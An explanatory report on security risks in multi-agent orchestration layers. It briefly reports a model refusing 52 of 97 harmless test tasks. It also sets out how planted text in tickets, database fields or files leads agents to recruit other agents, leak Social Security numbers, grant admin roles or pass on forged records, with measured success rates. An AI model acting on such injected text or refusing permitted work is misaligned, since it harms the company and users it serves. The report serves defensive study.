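# Security risks of multi-agent orchestration layers in enterprise AI systems

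## What the orchestration layer is and what it connects

A language model on its own only produces text, so companies build it into programs that can also look up an order, send an email or change a database entry. In an *agent*, the model chooses the steps towards a goal and the program carries them out with tools. Some firms now run several agents together, each with its own job. The *orchestration layer* is the software that coordinates them and gives them shared memory, tools and a way to exchange messages. It usually includes an *orchestrator*, often itself a language model, which splits a task and assigns the parts to agents.

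*The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of these designs, describes a progression from single agents with narrow tasks to loosely linked groups and then to orchestrated ones. It covers uses in insurance and banking claims, fraud detection, medical diagnostics and software engineering. This work tends to cross several systems. A claims handler, for example, needs the mailbox, the policy database and the payment system, and so do the agents that take over the handler's work. Security teams try to keep such systems separate so that someone who steals the password to one can't use it to enter the others. An orchestration layer reconnects them, so an attacker who gains influence over it may be able to reach them all.

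### The four parts

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as one whose agents use tools with delegated authority, share lasting memory, and coordinate through messages. It helps to treat the coordinating component, which assigns the work, as a fourth part because attackers can target it directly.

Coordination can be a fixed script, in which one agent always follows another, or a model can draw up a new plan for each request. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites HuggingGPT as an early example of the second approach, in which a central model planned the task and routed each piece to a specialist model. Later designs divided the work among a planner, a caller that operates the tools and a summariser. A company using a fixed script knows in advance which agents will act on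 a request, but when a model does the planning, the choice of agents depends on what the model reads along the way.

Shared memory is the stored material that several agents or sessions read, such as case notes, document indexes and past conversations. Xu and colleagues point out that the raw record of a long task is too large and noisy to stay useful. Working systems therefore compress it into summaries or keep it outside the model and fetch the relevant pieces. Either way, memory can carry a sentence from Monday's email to a different agent on Thursday, perhaps inside a summary that no longer mentions who wrote it.

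Agents read or change other systems through tool integrations. Each integration needs a credential, commonly an *access token*, which is a string of characters that a system issues to a program and the program sends with every request. A token has a scope, which is the list of actions it permits, and often an expiry date. Many tokens work for anyone who presents them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or an administrator revokes it.

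The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, gives these connections a common form. The maker of a product, or a company that uses it, writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists the available actions and the inputs each one needs, along with text descriptions that the model reads. Any agent software that supports the protocol can read the list and call the actions, so developers don't have to write a new connector for every pairing of agent and product. What an agent can do through the server still depends on the credentials the server uses.

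Inter-agent messages carry requests and results from one agent to another. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework in which an agent asks another for help exactly as it would call any other tool, and the receiving agent cannot detect whether a person or an agent made the call. The paper presents this as a strength because it keeps the code simple and easy to debug. But it also weakens security, because the receiving agent cannot apply a stricter rule to requests from other agents. Agents built by different companies can also exchange messages, through standards such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A).

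Products on sale already combine these parts. ServiceNow, whose software runs IT support and personnel requests for other businesses, sells agents that can use the internet and company data, edit data sources and, if the customer sets it up, remember facts from earlier conversations. According to the *AI Agents* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, they support both MCP and A2A. The person who designs an agent sets who may find and call it separately from what data it has when called.

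### One request, step by step

Tarn Kettles, an invented company that sells kettles by mail order, runs an orchestrator and three agents. The mail agent reads the support inbox and sends replies from the company's address. The records agent reads and edits customer records, and the refund agent can refund up to £200 without approval. They all read and write shared case notes, and each agent can send requests for help directly to the others.

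A customer writes to say that her kettle arrived cracked and that she has moved house. She asks for a £38 refund and gives her new address.

| What happens | Whose permissions do the work | What the layer stores |
|---|---|---|
| The mail agent opens the email | The mail agent's token for the inbox | The full text of the email, in the case notes |
| The orchestrator reads the notes and splits the job in two | The orchestrator's access to shared memory | A plan: change the address, refund £38 |
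| The records agent finds the order and changes the address | The records agent's token for the customer database | The order number, the old address and the new one |
| The refund agent checks the order and pays | The refund agent's token for the payment system | The amount and a payment reference |
| The mail agent writes back to the customer | The mail agent's token for sending mail | The reply, and a summary of the case for next time |

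The middle column lists none of the customer's permissions. She has no account on any of these systems, but her email changed a database and moved money, as the company intended the service to do. The payment system checked that the refund agent's token was valid and covered refunds, but the token contained no record that the request began with a message from outside. Anyone who knows the support address can use the same route.

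### Prompt injection

If the email contains, besides the complaint, a passage that reads like an order to the company's software, a language model may act on it, whereas a conventional program would file it with the rest of the message. *Prompt injection* is text that someone places in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the indirect form, which matters most here, the attacker has no access to the AI system but writes something that the system will later process.

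The weakness lies in how a model takes its input. Xu and colleagues give a formal account of an agent's loop that makes it easy to see. At step *t* the agent has a history *hₜ*, which contains the task, its earlier actions and whatever the tools have returned, and an internal memory *mₜ*. The model draws its next action *aₜ* from a probability distribution that depends on both:

aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ, mₜ)

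The tool then returns some feedback *fₜ*. The program adds the action, the feedback and the next observation *oₜ₊₁* to the history, and the loop starts again:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, fₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The notation comes from a survey of agent performance, but it also shows the security problem. When the mail agent opens an email, the body enters the history as *fₜ*. The operator's system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, also reaches the model as text. A single distribution depends on all of this text, and there is no separate channel for instructions where outsiders cannot write.

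Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. However, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on the comparison. According to the article, parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because they specify which part is data, so the database engine never runs that part as a command. A language model has no such division to enforce, because it only predicts the next token (roughly, the next piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious passages. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C thinks it very possible that nothing will ever eliminate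 the risk.

### The confused deputy, and reach

The harm an injection can cause is limited by what the model can do. A chatbot with no tools can give a wrong or embarrassing answer, while the refund agent at Tarn Kettles can pay people. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone tricks it into using authority that they lack themselves. If an outsider, who cannot issue refunds, sends an email that leads the mail agent to request one, the refund agent may pay it with a valid token because the request looks ordinary.

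Engineers can fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed. That means planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

The list of permissions is short for a single agent, but for an agent in a group it must also include what the agent can get others to do. This larger set is the agent's *reach*. Let P(x) be the permissions that a component x holds itself, and let D(x) be the set containing x and every component that x can cause to act, directly or through others. The reach of x is the union of P(y) over every y in D(x).

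At the start, the outsider can do one thing, which is to send an email to the support address. If that email gains control of the mail agent, the outsider gets:

- from the mail agent itself, the power to read the support inbox, to send mail in the company's name, and to read and write the case notes;
- through the records agent, the power to read and change any customer's record;
- through the refund agent, the power to pay out up to £200 at a time.

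Permissions can also allow more in combination than they do separately. If refunds go to the account named on the customer's record, anyone who can edit that record can choose where the money goes. Whoever set the £200 limit may have considered only the refund agent.

If Tarn Kettles stops the mail agent from messaging the other two agents, the mail agent can still reach almost as much as before, because it writes to the case notes, and the orchestrator reads those notes and can assign work to either of the other agents. Shared memory is a path of delegation, just as messages are, so a map of the system that shows only messages is incomplete. To reduce the mail agent's reach, Tarn Kettles needs a limit that applies on every path, such as a token that covers only the record of the customer who wrote in.

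Reach describes what an attack could affect in the worst case. To get that far, the injected text has to work on the first model and then survive each handover, and a later model may ignore or garble it. Experiments are needed to measure how often an attack gets all the way through.

### How many companies run agents together

Many surveys cover companies' use of agents, but KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) is one of the few that cover whether the agents work together. The accounting and consulting firm questioned 204 leaders of US organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion between 28 April and 25 May 2026. Eighteen per cent, or about 37 people, reported orchestrating multiple agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier. That doubling is based on few answers. Another 6% of respondents were developing or implementing multi-agent systems.

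In September KPMG put the share with multi-agent systems at 25%, up from 6% a quarter earlier, but the increase may largely reflect a change in which groups were counted. The 6% matches the spring survey's "developing or implementing" group, which excluded the 18% who were already orchestrating. Together the two groups made up 24%. KPMG's September summary has no separate figure for orchestration, and it applies the 25% to "developing or implementing" in one place and to "deployed" systems in another. If the 25% covers both groups, the share barely changed over the summer.

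Adoption outside the United States is similar. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) surveyed 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries and territories early in the year. TechInformed reported that 17% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems and 9% were orchestrating them across workflows. About a quarter of large organisations were therefore at least building such systems by mid-2026.

Figures for agents in general are higher. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). It includes agents that work alone, so it does not measure how many companies run them in groups.

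Many agents also ran for only a few steps without human intervention, at least in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, and 82% of the 111 who gave a stage of deployment had systems in production or in pilot. But according to the summary of that survey in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and developers deliberately kept them limited because reliability was their main difficulty. A ten-step limit guards against an agent that strays from its task, but it does less to prevent the attacks described here, since the whole refund at Tarn Kettles takes no more than ten steps.

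The median enterprise in VentureBeat's polling runs three orchestration platforms at once, which Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, attributes partly to distrust of vendors' security and permission controls. Each platform has its own tokens and its own rules about who may call what, and a single agent can have access across all of them. Formal management tends to come late. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), with 2,131 respondents, found that 86% of organisations with established returns on AI had a cross-functional or company-wide "AI management layer", compared with 31% of those still experimenting. The term covers controls and accountability as well as orchestration.

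The most common supervision plan among KPMG's US respondents in the spring, at 52%, was to have a person validate what agents produce without overseeing each action or decision. Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar concern about approval screens that show the first agent's stated aim but hide what the other agents do to achieve it. Their list of threats was generated by a model and then reviewed by an expert, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of what has. Still, the Tarn Kettles example has this gap, since a reviewer would see the reply to the customer and perhaps the size of the refund, but not the case notes or the messages that led to it.

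## ServiceNow's assistants, where one agent could recruit another

In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for online business applications, published an attack on Now Assist, the part of ServiceNow's platform that contains its AI agents. In the attack, a user who could not open other people's support tickets wrote one of their own. Its text led an administrator's agents to copy a restricted ticket to a place where the user could read it. ServiceNow's platform as a whole, not Now Assist alone, has 8,400 customer organisations, including 85% of the Fortune 500, according to AppOmni (2025).

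Aaron Costello, who led the research, called the attack a *second-order prompt injection*. An ordinary injection makes an agent misuse its own tools, while a second-order injection makes it enlist a more powerful agent. The agent that reads the attacker's text can therefore be harmless by itself.

### How Now Assist agents find each other

A feature called *agent discovery* lets Now Assist agents work together without anyone placing them in the same workflow. If an agent can't complete a request alone, the software looks for another agent that can help and hands it part of the job.

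Two components do this in the background. The AiA ReAct Engine manages the task, passing information between agents and delegating work to them. When it needs another agent, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. ServiceNow uses the word "orchestrator" more narrowly than most, since its Orchestrator only finds agents. AppOmni found that most users, and even platform administrators, don't realise either component exists.

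One agent can recruit another only under three conditions, and the default settings meet all of them:

- The language model must support discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or one from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and both supported it.
- The agents must belong to the same team. When an administrator deploys several agents to one channel, such as the standard chat assistant, the software puts them in one team automatically.
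- The second agent must be marked as discoverable, which the software does when someone publishes it.

An administrator who adds a ticket-summarising agent to a chat assistant that already has a record-editing agent therefore connects the two, perhaps without knowing it. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists a setting that keeps agents out of the chat assistant, but by default a routing component determines whether to bring them in.

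### The ticket demonstration

Costello put agents supplied by ServiceNow on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised incident tickets. Another could read, create and update records in any of ServiceNow's task tables, including those for tickets. He then created a low-privilege user, who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and filed a ticket as that user. The ticket's description contained instructions for any agent that read it.

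The administrator then set the first agent to work on the ticket. The instructions led it to recruit another agent. The agents read a ticket that the low-privileged user had no right to open and copied its contents into that user's own ticket, where the user could read them. Because the data never left ServiceNow, a company that watched only for files leaving its network would have missed the theft.

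ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and, on a system with email set up, to send out the contents of records. AppOmni didn't publish the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. Laboratory experiments have measured success rates on other systems.

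### Whose rights the agents used

Unlike the agents at Tarn Kettles, which each had their own token, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the conversation, unless the customer configures them otherwise. This rule is sensible for most purposes, because an agent working for a junior employee can't open a file that the employee couldn't, and the company doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions.

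The rule depends on the instructions coming from the person who started the task, which is no longer true once the agent reads a ticket that somebody else wrote. ServiceNow's access control lists, which set who may open which records, would have blocked the low-privileged user, but they allowed the request because it came from agents working for an administrator. The access controls worked as designed, but the agents were confused deputies, using the administrator's permissions to carry out the low-privileged user's instructions.

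The notation for reach needs a small change to fit this design. Let T(y) be the actions that agent y's tools can perform, and let R(u) be the rights of the user u who starts the task. D(x) is still x and everything it can cause to act, so the reach of agent x is

⋃ ( T(y) ∩ R(u) ), over every y in D(x)

This expression does not include the rights of whoever wrote the ticket. The same agent can reach more when an administrator runs it than when a junior employee does, even if both give it the same ticket.

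### AppOmni's advice

Every tool in Now Assist has an execution mode. An autonomous tool acts immediately, while a supervised one waits for the user to approve each action. AppOmni found that the ticket attack succeeds only when tools run autonomously, and advises customers to supervise any tool that changes records or sends email. An administrator who had asked for a summary would then see a request to copy a different ticket and could refuse it. A separate setting makes whole workflows autonomous, overriding the modes of individual tools. It is off by default, and AppOmni recommends leaving it off.

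AppOmni also advises customers to split their agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that one kind of task requires. This shrinks D(x), because a ticket-reading agent can't recruit a record-editing agent outside its team. Customers lose some of the convenience that discovery was meant to provide, and AppOmni concedes that some risk remains, since an attacker can still use an injection to misuse the team's own capabilities.

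Customers can shrink R(u) too. ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* describes "role masking", which limits the roles an agent can use while running its tools. A narrow enough mask keeps an agent started by an administrator from getting all of the administrator's rights.

The last recommendation is to monitor agents and compare the tools they use with their assigned task. AppOmni sells a product for this, AgentGuard, which it launched the day it published the research, so it has a commercial reason to overstate the danger. However, ServiceNow has confirmed the behaviour, so the central finding doesn't depend on AppOmni's account alone.

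Nobody has reported criminals using the technique against a ServiceNow customer. The AI Agent Index lists the finding as "risk research, not an incident report". It also found no published safety evaluations or third-party tests of ServiceNow's agents, so there is little independent evidence of how safe they are.

ServiceNow's built-in limits mostly address problems other than one agent recruiting another. For example, ServiceNow lists a kill switch for runaway agents, but by default it only issues a warning. It counts agents as runaway only when at least 25 records have each triggered them repeatedly, and an attack through a single ticket would stay well below that threshold.

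### Flaw or intended behaviour

When Costello reported his findings, ServiceNow's security team replied that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow would make no other changes. Costello told reporters that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", according to The Hacker News. He and ServiceNow disagree over whether customers should have to change settings to be safe from this behaviour.

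ServiceNow has a better case than some of the coverage suggested, because a customer who had changed no settings may have been safe from the ticket attack. TechRadar wrote that the attack needs a system left in its default setup, but it also needs autonomous tools, which may not have been the default. When Costello examined the record-management agent for a later disclosure, its tool for creating records was in supervised mode. ServiceNow's documentation also describes extra steps customers must take before running the supplied agents autonomously.

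Switching a tool to autonomous mode is ordinary, since it saves someone from repeatedly approving the same action. The person who does it is thinking about one agent and may not know that the software has already connected it to others. Costello complained that the settings "are easy to overlook", and he seems to be right about the grouping of agents. Keeping agents separate by default would be safer, because customers who want two agents to cooperate can put them in a team, but customers who have never heard of teams can't separate them.

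*ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes a related problem from an internal security test in 2025. Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, told Analytics India Magazine that the company's testers had talked an agent for routine personnel requests into changing employees' salaries. The agent had access to a function that could write to the pay database, although its job didn't require it. This account is second-hand and gives few details of the setup. If it is accurate, a single agent with one unnecessary permission could change salaries without recruiting another agent.

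### BodySnatcher

In January 2026 AppOmni disclosed a separate flaw, which it named BodySnatcher. An attacker with no account could act as any user of a customer's ServiceNow system, knowing little more than that user's email address. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

The cause was two mistakes in how the platform identified callers. ServiceNow lets outside programs such as Slack pass messages to its chatbot. A secret proves that a message comes from an approved program, and a linking rule matches the person who sent it to a ServiceNow account. AppOmni found that when ServiceNow added connections for outside AI agents, it gave them the same secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any system where those connections were active. The linking rule then accepted an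 email address as proof of identity, without requiring a password or a second check such as a code from a phone.

Costello considered these mistakes alone a fairly small risk. An impostor could message support staff in a colleague's name, but the replies went to an address the impostor didn't control. The flaw became critical because the same connection could start AI agents, which ran with the impersonated person's rights. In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had ServiceNow's stock record-management agent create an account and give it the administrator role. An agent with the same name had appeared in the ticket demonstration.

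Costello also found that this worked with any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the agent was not deployed on any channel. A company that listed only the agents in its chat windows would have underestimated what an attacker could reach.

Supervised execution didn't help either. The tool that created records was in supervised mode, and the agent asked for confirmation before each change. But it asked the user in the conversation, who was the impostor and could approve the changes. Supervision protects against the ticket attack because the real administrator sees the request in that case.

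AppOmni called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date but offered no ranking to support the claim. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) quotes Costello's narrower and better-supported claim that AI agents "significantly amplify" the impact of conventional flaws. In BodySnatcher, the agents turned a way to send misleading messages into a way to take over the whole system.

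CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, added to the catalogue entry on 14 January, also lists exploitation as "none".

### What a patch can fix

AppOmni reported BodySnatcher on 23 October 2025. On 30 October ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and, according to The Hacker News (2026), shared patches with partners and self-hosted customers. ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the record-management agent. The public catalogue entry followed on 12 January 2026 and lists the affected versions, so customers can check their version number to see whether they have the fix.

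| | Agent discovery | BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | An account that can file tickets, and a user with more rights whose agents read one | The shared secret and the email address of a user with enough rights |
| What goes wrong | Agents follow a stranger's text with the reader's rights | The system accepts a stranger as one of its users |
| Effect of supervised execution | Lets the real user refuse the action | None, because the impostor can approve it |
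| ServiceNow's response | Clearer documentation | New credentials, an agent removed, patched versions |
| Who has to act | Every customer that uses discovery | ServiceNow for most hosted systems, other customers for their own |

ServiceNow has dealt with many other bugs in the second way. In August 2026 it patched three maximum-severity vulnerabilities, two of which let attackers run their own code (Arghire, *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A month later it disclosed five more vulnerabilities, two of them rated 9.3 for severity (Security NEXT, *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性*, 2026). In June someone had apparently used a bug in a ServiceNow programming interface to get at customer data (Fadilpašić, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, 2026).

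Because the risk comes from a default setting, there is no patched version to install, so a scanner that compares version numbers will pass a fully updated system in which every agent shares one team. Customers who separate their agents have to keep checking, because the software groups and publishes new agents under the same defaults.

The distinction is less clear than it looks in the table. The catalogue entry classes BodySnatcher as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the overpowered agent better than it describes the weak identity check. ServiceNow removed that agent for its customers, which was a configuration change. AppOmni calls the repairs "point-in-time fixes" because a customer can later build an equally powerful agent or set up a connection with the same weak linking rule. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity when the system links accounts,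 reviewing agents before deployment, and switching off unneeded ones. ServiceNow's management console, AI Control Tower, flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

In October 2026 ServiceNow announced a more direct control, AI Passport. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes it as a signed credential that sets out an agent's identity, its permitted actions, the systems it can access and the person accountable for it. The platform checks these limits while the agent works, and is meant to carry them across agents and vendors. In a demonstration with a $25 limit, the system allowed an $18 refund and blocked a $40 one. Such limits restrict what an injection can achieve, but this check concerned the size of the refund, so an $18 refund prompted by a stranger's text would presumably have gone through too.

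## Experiments that measure how attacks spread through an orchestrator

AppOmni published no success rate for its ticket attack on ServiceNow's agents. Researchers can measure a success rate by building a small multi-agent system, planting an attack in something its agents read, and running it many times. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) did this for data theft in *OMNI-LEAK*, with 3,000 runs on each of five commercial models.

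### A theft that takes three agents

Their system has an orchestrator and two specialist agents. The SQL agent turns plain-English questions into database queries, and the notification agent sends emails. The database holds employee records in two tables, a public one that lists departments and a private one that contains Social Security numbers. The SQL agent can open the private table only when the user is authorized to see it. For all other users, the table's existence is hidden from the agent.

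An attacker without that right gains nothing by questioning the system directly. As in the ServiceNow demonstration, the attacker has to wait for somebody with more rights to put the agents to work:

1. The attacker places text in a department-name field of the public table.
2. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in, and the SQL agent reads the text while looking for the answer.
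3. The SQL agent follows the text and fetches the Social Security numbers, which this user's rights allow.
4. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to an outside address.
5. The orchestrator gives that job to the notification agent, which sends the email.

Naik and colleagues do not specify how the text gets into the table. They suggest it could come from a junior employee who is allowed to add records, or from a customer whose complaint the company files automatically.

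The researchers wrote ten attack texts in four styles of persuasion. Each text had two versions, one for an attacker who knows how the database is laid out and one for an attacker who doesn't. They tested every version on databases with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table, paired it with each of five harmless questions, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 10 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the right numbers reached the attacker's address.

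### How often the numbers leaked

The paper reports the expected number of questions per leak, which is the number of runs divided by the number of leaks, rounded up. The leak rates below are one divided by that figure, so a model that leaks once in every six questions has a rate of about 17%. Because of the rounding, the true rates can be a little higher. Each range covers the three databases.

| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't |
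|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 17–25% | 11–14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 6–11% | 5–7% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4–6% | 2–3% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0–0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked, and o4-mini leaked once in 3,000 runs. Hiding the layout roughly halved the leak rate for GPT-4.1 and made less difference for Gemini. Database size had no consistent effect. For GPT-4.1 mini on the largest database, the paper reports 11% in its main results and 8% in its appendix, but the ranking is the same with either figure.

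Because the text stays in the table, small leak rates add up over repeated questions. If each question leaks with probability *r*, the chance of at least one leak in *k* questions is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. At 17%, ten questions give an 84% chance. Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. That assumes each person asks about one question per day and everyone who asks has access to the private table. Even then, the chance of a leak after 500 questions is 63%. If only five people have access, 500 questions take 100 working days.

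Leak rates also varied widely between attack texts, which the averages don't show. On the largest database, with the layout known, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in at least 25% of runs under the most effective style of persuasion and in less than 3% under the least effective. An attacker who finds out which style works can succeed much more often than the averages in the table.

Users might notice something wrong before any data leaves, though, because the attacks also make answers to harmless questions less accurate. On the middle-sized database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of these questions correctly without an attack and about 64% with one. Even o4-mini, which leaked almost nothing, fell from 100% to below 80% on the largest database.

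### Resistance that depended on the task

Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when the attack aimed to copy the private numbers into the public table instead of emailing them. Naik and colleagues made this change to test the SQL agent alone and with only an orchestrator, because neither setup can send email. They kept the wording and persuasion almost the same. When the attacker knew the layout, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the numbers in 7–11% of runs and o4-mini in 1–6%.

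In the email version, Claude's SQL agent had regularly flagged the planted text as suspicious. Naik and colleagues guess that training against phishing led the model to flag unfamiliar email addresses, though they didn't test this. A company that tested only for data stolen by email would have judged this model safe, and would also have missed the ServiceNow ticket attack, which kept the data inside the platform.

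The researchers also tested the email system with a report-writing agent and a calendar agent added. Leaks became rarer in some cases and more common in others, which makes sense because the attack didn't need either new agent.

### A weak reader behind a strong orchestrator

Companies often mix models to save money, using a strong one to plan and cheaper ones for routine work. Naik and colleagues tried this with the most and least resistant models they tested. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the system leaked in 6–17% of runs. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it on, so Claude never saw the wording that might have revealed the attack. With the roles swapped, the system leaked in at most about 1% of runs.

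In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found the same weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used programming tools that run much newer models and can hand work to sub-agents. They had the tools answer 180 questions about fictional events using a store of files that contained forged records. The forgeries had two warning signs: they were older than the records they claimed to correct, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

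When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it gave the forged answer to 1 question out of 180. It gave the forged answer to 75 when the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 read the files and reported back, and to none when a second Opus 5 did. In Codex, with a different forgery, the strong model gave 0 forged answers when it worked alone, 44 with a weaker reader and 1 with an equally strong reader. Delegation itself was therefore not the main cause of the forged answers.

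Part of the failure was in Haiku's reports. Opus 5 pointed out the missing reference line every time it opened the forged file, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned it. The system answered wrongly in 54 of the 84 cases where the report didn't mention the missing line. It did so in 21 of the 96 cases where the report did mention it, so the orchestrator sometimes ignored a warning it had received.

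This experiment measured wrong answers, not stolen data, and the researchers made the products delegate every time. Having a weaker model do the reading adds risk mainly from attacks that the stronger model would catch. It adds little risk when the stronger model would fail anyway. For example, Codex's main model, working alone, accepted one kind of forgery 172 times out of 180.

Later agents seldom remove an error once it is inside the system. In a simulation, Wang and Mannby had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, write conclusions from a worker agent's report. When an attacker had misled the worker, the models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When they could also see the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases.

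The label on a message also affects whether models accept it. In another test, models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, and 46% of the time when the same text arrived as a message from a peer. An orchestrator gets most of its information as sub-agents' results, the form that models accepted more often.

### From the 2025 code attacks to newer models

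Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov described this misplaced trust a year earlier, in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). Their attacker wanted to run a program on the user's computer. In one version, an agent that reads files passes a forged error report to the orchestrator. As Wang and Mannby explain, the request is more credible by then because it comes from one of the system's own agents. Triedman and colleagues call this *laundering*. They found it could work even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused to do harm.

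The attack was demonstrated on several frameworks, which are ready-made packages for building multi-agent systems. In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), the security consultancy Trail of Bits rebuilt the target system on another framework, Google's Agent Development Kit. The system had an orchestrator, an agent that browses the web and an agent that runs code, and the attack came from malicious websites.

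Magentic-One, one of the original frameworks, remains vulnerable with current models. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, tested it without added defences and found that 65% of attacks succeeded with GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% with GPT-5.6 Terra. However, their attacker is stronger than Triedman's because it controls one of the agents outright and can choose what that agent reports and when. Triedman's attacker only writes something that an agent will read.

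Newer models are much better at resisting attackers who can only plant text. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested an attack that uses malicious websites to mislead a group of agents. The attack's success rate fell from 83% with GPT-5.2 to 50% with GPT-5.4, and from 69% with Claude 4.5 to 0% with Claude 4.6.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with 949 attacks per model on systems that handle office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Without extra defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and 0% with GPT-5.5.

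Part of that improvement may come from the test itself. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that it associated the environment with attacks. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored only 2.1%, but it completed just 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. The researchers also warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero does not mean it is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

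Wang and Mannby found that text openly giving orders to the AI failed everywhere they tried it, while forged records, which give no orders, often succeeded. Models have become better at rejecting commands hidden in data, but these results suggest that an attacker can still get a harmful result from false data that looks ordinary.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

A defence called CaMeL shows the gap between agents and systems most clearly, because it gives a single agent a firm guarantee. It splits the agent's work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program before any outside data arrives. The other reads the outside data but has no tools. Injected text can therefore change the content the agent handles, but it can't add a step to the plan.

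Peters-Gill and colleagues gave this protection to all three agents in a system much like the one in OMNI-LEAK. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, and a user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising the applicants. The SQL agent fetched the data and the orchestrator summarised it, both as planned. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent treats everything the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its plan followed the hidden instruction as well as the real request. It sent Julie the summary and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

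Every agent had followed a plan based on a request it treated as trusted. The guarantee failed when data passed between agents, because one agent's untrusted data became another's instructions.

The researchers also prove that this problem is general. They say that a system has *control-flow integrity* if trusted input alone determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Suppose agents in a system call other agents as tools, and agent *A* reads something an outsider can write. If *A* can call another agent, some request will lead *A* to include what it read in that agent's instructions. If *A* can't, some other agent calls *A*, and some request will make that agent call *A*, receive the outside text and include it in a second call to *A*. Either way, an agent plans from an outsider's words. Any such system with two or more agents therefore lacks control-flow integrity, even if each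 agent has it.

The proof assumes that users can ask for any such combination of steps. It shows only that some request opens the gap, not that most do. In the 949-attack test, protecting each agent separately cut the average success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still succeeded used the gap between agents. A version of CaMeL that keeps outside data separate when agents call each other stopped those attacks too.

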